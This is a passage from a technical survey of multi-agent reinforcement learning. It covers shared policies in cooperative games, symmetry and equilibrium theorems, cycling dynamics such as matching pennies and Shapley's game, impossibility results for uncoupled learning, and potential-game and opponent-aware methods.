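The number of prescriptions limits the approach. If two agents have five actions each, and one has two possible pieces of private information and the other three, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sets of prescriptions at a single decision. For larger games, Sokota and colleagues use a neural network to propose a limited number of sets, then evaluate each one. Their method found an optimal policy in most runs on two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions. An earlier method, the Bayesian action decoder, scales to the two-player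 version of the card game Hanabi, but its approximations make it miss the optimum even in games small enough to solve by checking every joint policy.

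## Training all agents with one shared policy

The learning rules covered so far give each agent its own policy. In deep reinforcement learning, designers often train one neural network instead and run a copy in every agent, which researchers call parameter sharing. Each copy acts on its own agent's observations, but all the agents' experience updates the same parameters, so ten agents supply ten times as much training data as one. Sharing works best when the agents should behave alike. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested a game that rewards agents for choosing the same action. With 16 agents, a shared policy earned the maximum average reward of 1.00, while separately trained policies earned 0.07.

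Copies that observe the same thing choose each action with the same probability, which is a handicap when the agents should do different things. The two taxis with permits for both trips earn 2 if they take different trips and 1 if they take the same one. If a shared policy sends each taxi to work with probability p, the expected payoff is

U = 1 + 2p − 2p²

This is highest at p = 1/2, where each taxi chooses as if by coin toss. The best shared policy therefore earns 1.5, three quarters of the team optimum.

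The loss is larger if agents get nothing for choosing the same action. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies the XOR game, which pays 1 if two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. A shared policy can earn at most 0.5 on average, and only if the agents keep randomising. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) tests ordinary shared policies on this game. They succeeded half the time when the agents sampled their actions from the policy, but never when each agent took the policy's most probable action, as designers often have agents do after training.

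The loss can also grow with team size. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game for an even number n of agents, in which the reward is 1 only if the first half of the team all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. The best shared policy has an expected reward of 2/2ⁿ, which is about 0.2% of the optimum with ten agents. Much of this loss arises because the game fixes which agents must match. If any split into five and five counted, agents choosing by coin toss would succeed about 25% of the time.

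### Symmetric games and symmetric policies

A symmetry of a common-payoff game is a reordering ρ of the agents that never changes the payoff when the agents exchange policies accordingly:

U(π_ρ(1), …, π_ρ(n)) = U(π₁, …, πₙ) for every joint policy π

The game is totally symmetric if this holds for every reordering. The taxi game is totally symmetric when both taxis have both permits, but not when each has a different permit. A joint policy is symmetric if any two agents that the chosen symmetries can swap have the same policy.

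A designer can require less symmetry among the agents' policies than the game has. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, and each holds either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the robot there and the two at the neighbouring corners. Each group adds 2 to the payoff if it can get both food and drink, 1 if only drink, and 0 if no drink. If all four robots share a policy, their best policy is to hold drink with probability 0.586, which gives an expected payoff of 6.63. If only robots at opposite corners have to share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and the payoff is 8.

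Exchanging two agents' policies does not change the expected payoff, even in asymmetric surroundings, if every agent is equally likely to start in each position and the designer chooses the policies before the positions are known.

### Why a local optimum is an equilibrium

Gradient ascent on a shared policy can be expected to find, at best, a local optimum among symmetric policies, where no small change to the shared policy improves the payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a common-payoff game, every such optimum is a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

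To see why, suppose one agent could raise the payoff by g by switching to action a. Let each of the n agents that share its policy switch to a independently with a small probability δ.

- With probability nδ(1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹, exactly one agent switches. The expected payoff rises by g whichever agent it is, because the agents are interchangeable.
- With probability at most n(n − 1)δ²/2, two or more agents switch. This may do harm, but the loss cannot exceed some fixed amount L.

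The payoff therefore changes by at least

nδ(1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹ g − n(n − 1)δ²L/2

The gain is proportional to δ and the loss to δ², so the gain outweighs the loss when δ is small enough. A small change to the shared policy would then improve it, which means the policy was not a local optimum.

For example, if both taxis go to work with probability 0.3, they earn 1.42. One taxi could raise this to 1.70 by always going to work. The shared policy can also improve, as the proof implies. If both taxis go to work with probability 0.37, they earn 1.47.

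A shared policy can be an equilibrium without being the best shared policy. Suppose each group of passengers is large enough to need both taxis. The payoff is then 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing fair coins is still an equilibrium, but its expected payoff is 0.5, the lowest of any shared policy.

The theorem also holds approximately when the payoffs are nearly identical. If each agent's payoff is within ε of the common one, no agent can gain more than 2ε by switching alone.

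Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, extend the analysis to symmetries that exchange actions as well as agents. They show that the symmetric equilibria of a common-payoff game are exactly the points where gradient ascent on a shared policy stops. This is because interchangeable agents all have the same gradient at a shared policy, so a step that improves the shared policy also improves each agent's policy while the others stay fixed. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) makes a similar point about sampled training: on average, the shared update is the one that would improve a randomly chosen agent while its partners keep the current policy.

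Sharing a policy makes equilibria harder to compute. If agents can use different policies, a planner with the full payoff table can find an optimal equilibrium by looking up the largest entry. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a symmetric equilibrium, in which all agents use the same policy, is CLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as the general problem gradient descent solves. A fundamentally faster method than gradient descent would be a major breakthrough in complexity theory. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) proves the same for just two agents. Finding the best shared policy, rather than just an equilibrium, is NP-hard.

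### Retraining one agent, or several

If a shared policy has reached a local optimum, fine-tuning one agent while the others stay as they are cannot raise the team's payoff. For example, when one of two taxis chooses by coin toss, the expected payoff is 1.5 whatever the other does, but changing both taxis together can raise it to 2.

Improving on the best shared policy sometimes requires changing more than two agents. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Every other combination earns 0. The best shared policy is for all ten to choose a, and the designer would have to change all ten to gain anything. If each robot instead chose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only 39% of the time, so the reward for splitting the roles would have to exceed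 about 2.6 for a shared policy to do better by attempting the split.

Fine-tuning one agent may still help if training stopped before reaching a local optimum. The theorem also requires that a policy can move a little probability to any single action. A softmax policy can do this, but a policy that draws a continuous action from a normal distribution cannot, so the proof does not apply directly to many robot controllers.

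### Which shared optima survive small joint changes

Emmons and colleagues' second theorem concerns small changes that differ between agents. In a non-degenerate game, a local optimum among symmetric policies is also a local optimum among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic. A degenerate game is one with either of the following:

- a deterministic equilibrium at which at least two agents could each switch actions alone without changing the payoff;
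- a mixed equilibrium at which every combination of the actions in use gives the same payoff.

At a deterministic optimum of a non-degenerate game, at most one agent can deviate alone without lowering the payoff. If each agent deviates with a small probability, two agents deviate at once much less often than one does alone, so the losses from single deviations outweigh any gain from double ones. A mixed optimum is unstable for much the same reason as the fully mixed equilibria discussed earlier. No agent can change the payoff alone, but some small joint change raises it.

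The coin-tossing taxis are at a saddle point of this kind. If they start to learn separately in small steps, any slight difference between their policies grows until they reach the optimum of 2.

The same instability can do harm when agents react abruptly. Suppose each taxi's owner adds a private bonus of 0.01 for the work trip. Each taxi now strictly prefers work if its partner tosses a coin. If both switch at once, neither picks up the other passengers, and the common payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues simulated this in random games with unstable optima. They made tiny changes to the payoffs, chosen to do the most damage, and had every agent switch at once to its best response. The average loss was between 56% and 90% of the expected payoff, depending on the size of the game.

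The theorem fails without its non-degeneracy condition. Suppose two agents earn 1 whenever at least one of them chooses a. They earn slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. The best shared policy is deterministic and has both agents choose a. Yet the agents earn more on average if one shifts a little probability from a to b and the other shifts a little from a to c.

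### How often shared optima are unstable

To find out how common instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 random games and 100 coordination games, all symmetric and common-payoff, for each combination of 2 to 5 agents and 2 to 5 actions. For the random games, they drew payoffs between −100 and 100. In the coordination games, the highest payoffs always went to outcomes where all agents chose the same action. The researchers searched each game for the best shared policy with ten runs of SLSQP, a standard local optimiser, and ten runs of replicator dynamics. They had no independent way to know the true best policy, so they used the best of the 20 results.

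That policy was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on the setting, and in none of the coordination games. With two agents and two actions, the best shared policy is mixed exactly when the payoff for choosing different actions is higher than both payoffs for choosing the same one. If the three payoffs are independent and random, this happens with probability 1/3, which is consistent with the 36% found in 100 such games.

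Single runs became less reliable as games grew:

| Type of game | Agents and actions | Single SLSQP run | Best of ten SLSQP runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 and 2 | 92% | 100% |
| Random | 5 and 5 | 31% | 91% |
| Coordination | 2 and 2 | 59% | 99% |
| Coordination | 5 and 5 | 25% | 92% |

The results for replicator dynamics were similar. Across all settings and both methods, the best of ten runs matched the best known result in at least 87% of games. If a single run had a 31% chance of success in every game, at least one of ten runs would succeed 98% of the time, so some games must be much harder than average. The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because the best known results came partly from these same runs.

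Restarting training is therefore worthwhile, but it only helps to find the best shared policy. No number of restarts gets coin-tossing taxis above 1.5.

### Memory and richer observations

In a game with states, the equilibrium theorem applies to policies that randomly choose a complete contingency plan at the start. A neural network usually randomises separately at each step. The two kinds of policy are equivalent if each agent remembers everything it has observed and done, but not if it forgets.

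A team of copies resembles one forgetful agent that cannot tell which of several decisions it is facing. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the points where gradient ascent stops for such an agent are equilibria in a weaker sense. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that the agent cannot gain by deviating at one decision if it follows its policy at all the others. The team might still gain if one copy changed its behaviour throughout the game.

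Memory can also let copies take different roles. Suppose the taxis play every day and remember the previous day. Under their shared policy, each taxi chooses its trip by tossing a coin until they take different trips, then keeps repeating its own. They waste one day on average before settling, so their long-run average payoff is 2. Tewolde and colleagues use a similar policy for a repeated game in which two agents have to pick the same colour.

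Agents that share a policy can also act differently when their observations differ. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) trained teams to move to several goals. When agents with a shared network could sense each other well enough, they learned to behave differently from one another, and separate networks no longer had an advantage.

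Amir and colleagues also give a test for whether agents need to differ. Each agent divides its effort among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. If spreading the same total effort more evenly among agents never lowers a task's score, identical agents do as well as different ones. If it always lowers the score, different agents do better, unless the best plan for identical agents puts everyone on one task.

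Suppose four agents, each with one unit of effort, share four tasks. Each task's score is the most effort any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lowest of the four scores. A team whose agents each specialise in a different task earns 1, while a team of identical agents, who must each split their effort across all the tasks, earns 1/4. If each task's score is instead the average effort, both teams earn 1/4. This comparison assumes that agents can divide their effort. When they can't, as with a taxi that can't be in two places at once, specialising can raise the reward even if scores are averages.

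### Giving copies a way to differ

The simplest remedy is to add each agent's identifier to its observations. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can then represent a different policy for each agent. Fu and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents have to cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one must wait for the other. Separate policies and a shared policy with identifiers both reached the optimum of −0.48, while a plain shared policy scored −0.64. Adding identifiers also raised the win rate on nine of ten StarCraft battle maps. Separate policies did worse than the plain shared policy on seven of the ten, probably because each network had less data to learn from.

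Identifiers allow agents that share a policy to behave differently, but this behaviour may still be hard to learn. Tessera and colleagues compared the three approaches in repeated games that reward either different or identical actions, and averaged the reward over ten training runs.

| Agents | Reward for | Separate policies | Shared policy | Shared policy with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
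| 2 | Different actions | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 16 | Different actions | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2 | Identical actions | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 16 | Identical actions | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With 16 agents, adding identifiers to the shared policy's input recovered little of the benefit of separate policies and lost almost half the benefit of sharing. Tessera and colleagues found that updates for different agents pulled the network's parameters in opposing directions. This conflict nearly vanished when the network received only the identifier, but most tasks require observations as well. They therefore used a second network to generate the weights of each agent's policy from its identifier. This method performed competitively in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, though it can need more parameters.

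Another option is to train one policy for each role. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) groups agents that appear to have similar tasks and trains one policy per group. This keeps much of the efficiency of sharing, but it would put two identical taxis in the same group, so the designer would have to assign their roles.

Agents can also act in sequence, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. Fu and colleagues tried this with four agents that had to choose four different actions. The agents learned to use all 24 successful combinations, whereas agents with separate policies settled on one. Acting in sequence requires a channel for announcing actions, and learning is slower in large teams. Identical agents also need some way to decide who goes first.

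A random signal that all agents see helps them to agree on one of several equally good options, but it cannot send identical taxis to different places, because both respond to it in the same way. The taxis need private random numbers that they can compare. Suppose each draws k random bits and broadcasts them, and the taxi with the larger number goes to work. If the numbers are equal, both toss a coin. Ties have probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected payoff is

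U = 2 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹

One bit each raises the payoff from 1.5 to 1.75, and ten bits raise it to 1.9995.

Patil and colleagues built this idea into a neural network. At every step, each agent broadcasts a random number, and the network makes each agent ignore teammates with lower numbers. Agents trained this way always succeeded in the two- and three-agent versions of the XOR game. With five agents, training did not converge, even with additional rewards. Random play earns a reward only 3.8% of the time in the five-agent version, so the agents had little to learn from.

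In a StarCraft battle, the method won 83% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary methods. But it won 50% of larger battles without retraining, while versions without the ranking won none. In a food-gathering task, the ranking made little difference, because the agents' positions already gave them different observations.

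## What happens when the agents' payoffs differ

When agents share a payoff and take small steps, gradient play never lowers the team's payoff, so it cannot cycle. This guarantee no longer holds when their payoffs differ. Learning may never settle, as in matching pennies, or it may quickly settle on an outcome that is bad for both agents, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A better learning rule can often stop the cycling. Avoiding the bad outcome usually requires different payoffs or a rule that accounts for how the other agents learn.

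### Circling in matching pennies

Agent A again wants the two choices to match, and agent B wants them to differ. Let A play heads with probability 1/2 + x and B with probability 1/2 + y. Their expected payoffs are 4xy and −4xy, so the slopes are

∂U_A/∂x = 4y and ∂U_B/∂y = −4x

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The direction of movement (4y, −4x) is always at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium to (x, y), so with infinitely small steps the agents circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With steps of size h, the squared distance becomes

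(x + 4hy)² + (y − 4hx)² = (1 + 16h²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + 16h²). With h = 0.05, the distance grows by 2% per step, or 87% per lap of about 32 steps. Agents that start 0.1 from the equilibrium take about 82 steps to reach a distance of 0.5, the smallest at which a probability can hit 0 or 1. Projection then keeps them inside the square of valid policies, and they keep circling near its edge. Reducing h to 0.005 cuts the growth to 6.5% per lap, but no positive step size removes it.

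When the learning steps are small, each agent plays heads half the time on average over a full cycle, which matches the equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, warn that such averages can converge even when the play itself is periodic or chaotic. If training stops while an agent always plays heads, the deployed agent will lose every round to an opponent that notices, however good its average policy was.

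A small change to the rule turns the spiral inward. Each agent replaces the current slope g with 2g minus the previous slope, which extrapolates the partner's movement. With h = 0.05, the distance shrinks by about 2% per step. Milionis and colleagues list several methods of this kind that provably converge in two-agent games where one agent's gain is the other's loss.

### The Jacobian

The game's Jacobian shows why a potential excludes this rotation. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²Uᵢ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, which measures how agent i's slope changes when agent j moves. For matching pennies, the rows are (0, 4) and (−4, 0), and the eigenvalues are ±4i, where i is now the square root of −1. Near an equilibrium, a step of size h multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + hλ. An imaginary λ rotates the displacement, and here the length of 1 + 4hi is the factor √(1 + 16h²)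 derived above.

If a potential Φ exists, the Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives of Φ. The order of differentiation does not matter, so the matrix is symmetric and therefore has only real eigenvalues. So displacements can grow or shrink but cannot rotate. For the two taxis with both permits, the Jacobian has rows (0, −2) and (−2, 0) and eigenvalues 2 and −2, which makes the mixed equilibrium a saddle.

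Some conflict is harmless. Suppose a match is worth c to both agents and also transfers m from B to A, with the signs reversed for a mismatch. The payoffs are then 4(c + m)xy and 4(c − m)xy, and the eigenvalues are

±4√(c² − m²)

When m is smaller than c, both agents prefer to match, the eigenvalues are real, and gradient play ends at a match from almost every starting point. When m exceeds c, B prefers a mismatch and the agents' strategies circle.

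Mazumdar and colleagues show that without a potential, gradient play can even settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. For example, let A choose x and B choose y, with payoffs

U_A = x²/2 + 3xy and U_B = −y² − 3xy

At x = y = 0, A would gain by moving in either direction. Yet the eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 2.6i, so learners that start nearby spiral into this point. If A increases x, B responds by lowering y, which leads A to reduce x again.

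Learners can also avoid a genuine equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues tested policy gradients on linear-quadratic games, in which agents steer a shared system whose state changes linearly and each agent tries to minimize its own quadratic cost. In many of these games, the learners almost surely avoided an equilibrium at which no agent could gain from any change to its own policy, however large. With only one agent, policy gradients provably reach the optimum of a linear-quadratic problem.

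*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) reviews conditions that restore convergence. Natural policy gradients converge in finite-horizon linear-quadratic games if the system has enough random noise. An exact potential would also help, but this condition is restrictive when every agent reacts to the full state and easier to satisfy when each agent controls its own separate system.

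### Shapley's cycle

Cycling is not peculiar to gradients. In fictitious play, each agent counts how often its partner has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. The frequencies converge in matching pennies, but they fail to converge in games like this one:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **a1** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **a2** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

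From (a0, b1), B does better with b2. A then does better with a1, B with b0, A with a2, B with b1, and A with a0, which returns them to (a0, b1). Each run has to outweigh the record of earlier ones, so it lasts about 1.47 times as long as the run before. When a run ends, it makes up almost a third of the history, so the frequencies keep swinging however long the agents play. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) trace results of this type to Lloyd Shapley's 1964 work.

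Although play never settles, the agents together earn more in this cycle than at the game's only equilibrium. In each round of the cycle, one agent earns 1 and the other earns 0, for a total of 1. At the equilibrium, both choose uniformly at random and together earn 2/3 per round on average.

### Settling on a bad outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, independent learners reach the equilibrium, but it is worse for both agents than cooperating. An agent that cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 whatever its partner does, so each agent's payoff has slope −1 everywhere in its own probability of cooperating. If both agents start by cooperating 90% of the time and use a step size of 0.1, both always defect after nine steps. Because the slopes are constant, the Jacobian is zero and the learning dynamics don't rotate. The equilibrium gap falls to zero, but each agent gets −2, when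 each would get −1 if both cooperated.

Agents that learn their own payoffs more accurately will still defect, because defecting gives each agent a higher payoff. Changing their rewards can lead them to cooperate. An agent that cooperates loses 1 but raises its partner's payoff by 2. If each agent's reward is its own payoff plus a fraction w of its partner's, cooperating changes that reward by 2w − 1, so both agents learn to cooperate when w is above one half. Setting w = 1 rewards both agents for the total payoff, as in a common-payoff game.

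### What the impossibility theorems exclude

Hart and Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if each agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. Independent gradient learners satisfy this condition. They prove a theorem about deterministic uncoupled rules that adjust strategies smoothly in continuous time, keep no memory beyond the current strategies and make equilibria robustly stable. For an example game with a single equilibrium, they show that no such rule converges in every game close to it.

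The proof uses a game in which three agents each have two actions. Agent 1 receives 1 if its choice differs from agent 2's, agent 2 receives 1 if its choice differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 receives 1 if its choice differs from agent 1's. In the only equilibrium, every agent plays each action with probability 1/2.

1. Change agent 3's payoff slightly, so that it is indifferent only if agent 1 plays its first action with probability y instead of 1/2. The equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2), and a convergent rule must leave agent 1 at rest there.
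2. Agent 1's own payoff has not changed, and its rule cannot depend on agent 3's. The rule must therefore leave agent 1 at rest at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game too.
3. This holds for every y near 1/2, so agent 1's adjustment does not react to its own probability. Its diagonal entry in the rule's Jacobian is zero, and so are those of the other two agents.
4. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here zero. At a stable equilibrium all of them would have negative real parts, so their sum would be negative.

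The argument's first step fails for a team, because nobody can change agent 3's payoff in a common-payoff game without also changing agent 1's. An agent that knows its own payoff function therefore knows everyone's. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge in some special families, including two-agent potential games and two-agent zero-sum games, because one agent's payoffs in these games carry information about the other's.

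In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) drop the restriction on information, so their theorem also applies to agents that know every payoff. They consider any deterministic, continuous rule that stays put at every equilibrium. They call it Nash convergent if some continuous function falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They give a game with two agents and three actions each for which no such rule is Nash convergent. The game's equilibria form a closed loop inside a solid space of joint strategies, and no continuous motion can shrink a solid space onto a loop in this way.

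The result extends to approximate equilibria, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Milionis and colleagues calculate that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, convergence to these equilibria is ruled out for any ε up to about 0.09. This holds for a set of games with positive volume, but it requires the rule to stay put at every approximate equilibrium, which is a stronger demand than staying put at every exact one.

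Loops of exact equilibria depend on coincidences among the payoffs, and almost no game has them. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that convergent rules exist for all other games. One rule is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. This requires first computing the equilibrium, which is a PPAD-complete problem, and researchers do not expect a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem. Even in the game with the loop, this rule leads from every starting point to some equilibrium, because the theorem excludes only the stricter form of convergence.

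Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the obstacle is computational. They expect that if a rule converged in every game and each of its steps took polynomial time, all PPAD problems would have polynomial-time algorithms. They have not proved this, but they did prove that if such a rule also came with an efficiently computable function that tracks its progress, PPAD would equal CLS, the class of problems that captures the difficulty of gradient descent. In a common-payoff game, the payoff itself is such a function.

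### What uncoupled learners can still reach

Agents can get around both theorems by acting randomly. Hart and Mas-Colell prove in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in any game that has such an equilibrium. These rules are search procedures, so they may take a very long time.

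Memory can also help learners reach an equilibrium. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) give gradient learners additional internal variables, which can hold forecasts or summaries of the past. For any isolated equilibrium at which all agents use all their actions, some version of the rule converges from nearby strategies, but every version fails in some other game. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) extend this to more general rules and construct pairs of games for which no single rule can learn the mixed equilibrium of both.

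The 2023 paper shows that a learning rule can reach the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game only if the rule's internal variables are unstable, meaning they may grow without bound even when the payoffs they respond to stay constant. This is reassuring for teams, because learners with stable internal variables will not converge to outcomes like the taxis' coin-tossing.

The broadest positive result concerns average play. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its single best fixed action throughout. If every agent's average regret tends to zero, the observed frequencies of joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. In a correlated equilibrium, which is a stronger condition, no agent would gain by deviating even after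 learning which action it was assigned. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often credit no-regret learners with reaching a correlated equilibrium, which requires a stronger notion of regret.

In Shapley's game, the uniform distribution over the six cells of the cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium because each agent gets 1/2 on average, while any fixed action would get 1/3. But coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak condition. Always playing the centre of the penalty game also satisfies it, although this gives a payoff of 2 instead of 10.

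Adding states to the game makes even this harder. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies agents that share no information or random numbers. It shows that if PPAD problems take nearly exponential time, such agents cannot in general compute accurate coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time, whatever the discount factor. The paper's algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

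### Nearly common payoffs

In many teams, the agents' payoffs differ only slightly. Suppose every agent's payoff stays within ε of a common payoff, and any agent that deviates by itself from the team optimum lowers the common payoff by at least d. The agent then gains at most 2ε − d by deviating, so the optimum remains an equilibrium if ε is below d/2. In the penalty game with k = −10, the good corners therefore remain equilibria if ε is below 5, and the mediocre centre remains one if ε is below 1.

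Even small differences in payoffs can stop learning from settling. Suppose two agents share a payoff and each also picks a colour that has no effect on it. A privately gains 0.01 if the colours match and loses 0.01 if they differ, and B's private payoff is the opposite. The agents will cycle through colours forever. The team's payoff does not suffer, and neither agent could gain more than 0.02 by changing its colour.

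An α-potential game generalises this case. It has a function Φ such that, whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in Φ is within α of the change in that agent's payoff. If every agent's payoff is within ε of a common payoff, α is at most 2ε, but in a game with states the differences add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards that differ from the common reward by up to 0.01 per step can make values differ by 1, so α can be as large as 2.

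Etesami bounds the average equilibrium gap of independent learners in such games, when each agent sees the state and its own costs. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, part of the bound shrinks as 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving that part takes 16 times as many rounds. If they update after every step, it shrinks as 1/T^(2/15), and halving it takes about 180 times as many. The other terms do not shrink with T. They grow with α, with any bias in the agents' estimates, and with how strongly one agent's action affects the next state. When Φ is itself the value of some underlying reward function, the bound contains α only as a single added term. In other games, the analysis can amplify α. The bound is consistent with the endless circling over colours because it covers the average gap.

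### Converting a game into a potential game

If the designer controls the rewards, a more direct approach is to replace them with ones that have a potential. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*, do this in three steps:

1. Draw an arrow between joint actions wherever one agent can switch without losing.
2. Merge all joint actions that lie on a common loop of arrows, and give them the same value.
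3. Assign the remaining values so that they rise along each arrow by at least what the switching agent gains, and pay every agent that value.

The experiment used replicator dynamics to simulate learning in 1,000 random games with two agents and ten actions each. Learning converged in 96.6% of the converted games and 8.6% of the originals. The comparison favours conversion somewhat, because each original game ran no longer than its converted version needed. Agents trained on the converted games earned an average of 0.76 under the original rewards, compared with 0.79 for those trained on the originals.

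The conversion addresses cycling but not bad equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gives both agents a payoff equal to the number of defectors, so they still learn to defect. In matching pennies, all four cells lie on one loop, so they all give the same payoff and the agents have nothing to learn. The algorithm also needs the full payoff table, so it is impractical for large teams.

### Gradients that account for a partner's learning

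Agents can sometimes avoid a bad equilibrium, without any change to their payoffs, if they consider how their own behaviour affects what their partners learn. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, hunting stag together gives the highest payoff, but hunting hare is safer. If the first hunter hunts stag with probability p and the second with probability q, the slope of the first hunter's expected payoff with respect to p is 3q − 2.

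Now suppose the first hunter expects the second to take a gradient step of size η and maximises its payoff after that step. To first order, its slope gains the term

η · ∂U₁/∂q · ∂²U₂/∂p∂q = η · (3p + 2) · 3

The first factor after η is how much the hunter gains if its partner hunts stag more often. The second is how much the hunter's own stag hunting strengthens the partner's incentive to hunt stag. Both are positive, so the term always pushes the hunter toward stag. If both hunters use the term with η = 0.05, the boundary between the basins moves from p + q = 1.33 to p + q = 0.99, and the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from 22% to 51%.

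*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-MAPG, which looks several updates ahead and adds separate corrections for the agent's own future learning and its partners'. On a grid of 441 starting policies in a Stag Hunt, the share leading to cooperation rose from 27.0% with ordinary policy gradients to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. Every starting policy that led to cooperation with ordinary policy gradients also did so with Meta-MAPG.

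Shcherbinin and colleagues then switched off one correction at a time, over 100 runs per setting:

| Method | Cooperation in the Stag Hunt | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Partner-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

The gain comes from accounting for the partners rather than from taking larger steps, because ordinary gradients scaled up to the same size reached only 27.2%.

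The correction usually does not vanish at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it may settle slightly away from one. Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest switching it off once the agents have entered the right basin. In their Stag Hunt, switching it off made no detectable difference, with cooperation in 42.5% of runs compared with 41.25%.

The evidence from neural networks is weak. In Overcooked, a cooking game that requires coordination, agents with the partner correction had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary independent learners. But 4.68 of that 4.77 came from one of the 25 runs, which scored 117, and the median return was zero for every method. In a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents learned to defect with every method.

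### Teams against other teams

When two teams compete, the members of each team may share a payoff while the teams' interests conflict. Suppose an attacker chooses one of two gates, and two guards stop the attacker only if both stand at that gate. If all three choose by separate coin tosses, the guards stop the attacker a quarter of the time, and no one can do better by changing strategy alone. If the guards instead toss one coin and both go to the gate it selects, they stop the attacker half the time.

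The second outcome is a team-Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain even if all its members change actions together. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2024) proposes a learning rule that approximately reaches it. The members of each team use log-linear learning, with payoffs averaged over the long-run frequencies of the other teams' joint actions. Ordinary fictitious play can get stuck because it also averages over teammates' past actions.

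In the long run, the total amount that the teams could gain by changing their joint strategies is at most

τ log|A|

where τ is the temperature and |A| is the number of joint actions of all agents. For two teams of three agents with two actions each and τ = 0.05, the limit is 0.21. As with a single team, revising independently raises the limit, but only slightly if revisions are rare.

The guarantee requires that teams interact in pairs, that each team has a potential and that the potentials sum to zero. It applies to average play, not to each round. The guards tend to choose the same gate as in the previous round, so an attacker that watched for this habit could do better than one that responds only to how often they choose each gate.

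### Unequal learning rates and unequal information

In a game with a potential, differences in learning rate leave the equilibria unchanged but move the boundaries between their basins. Take the two-action game with payoffs of 10 and 2 and a penalty of 10 for a mismatch. With equal rates, the agents reach the better equilibrium if p + q is above 0.75. If A learns four times as fast as B, the condition becomes

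p + 2q > 1.125

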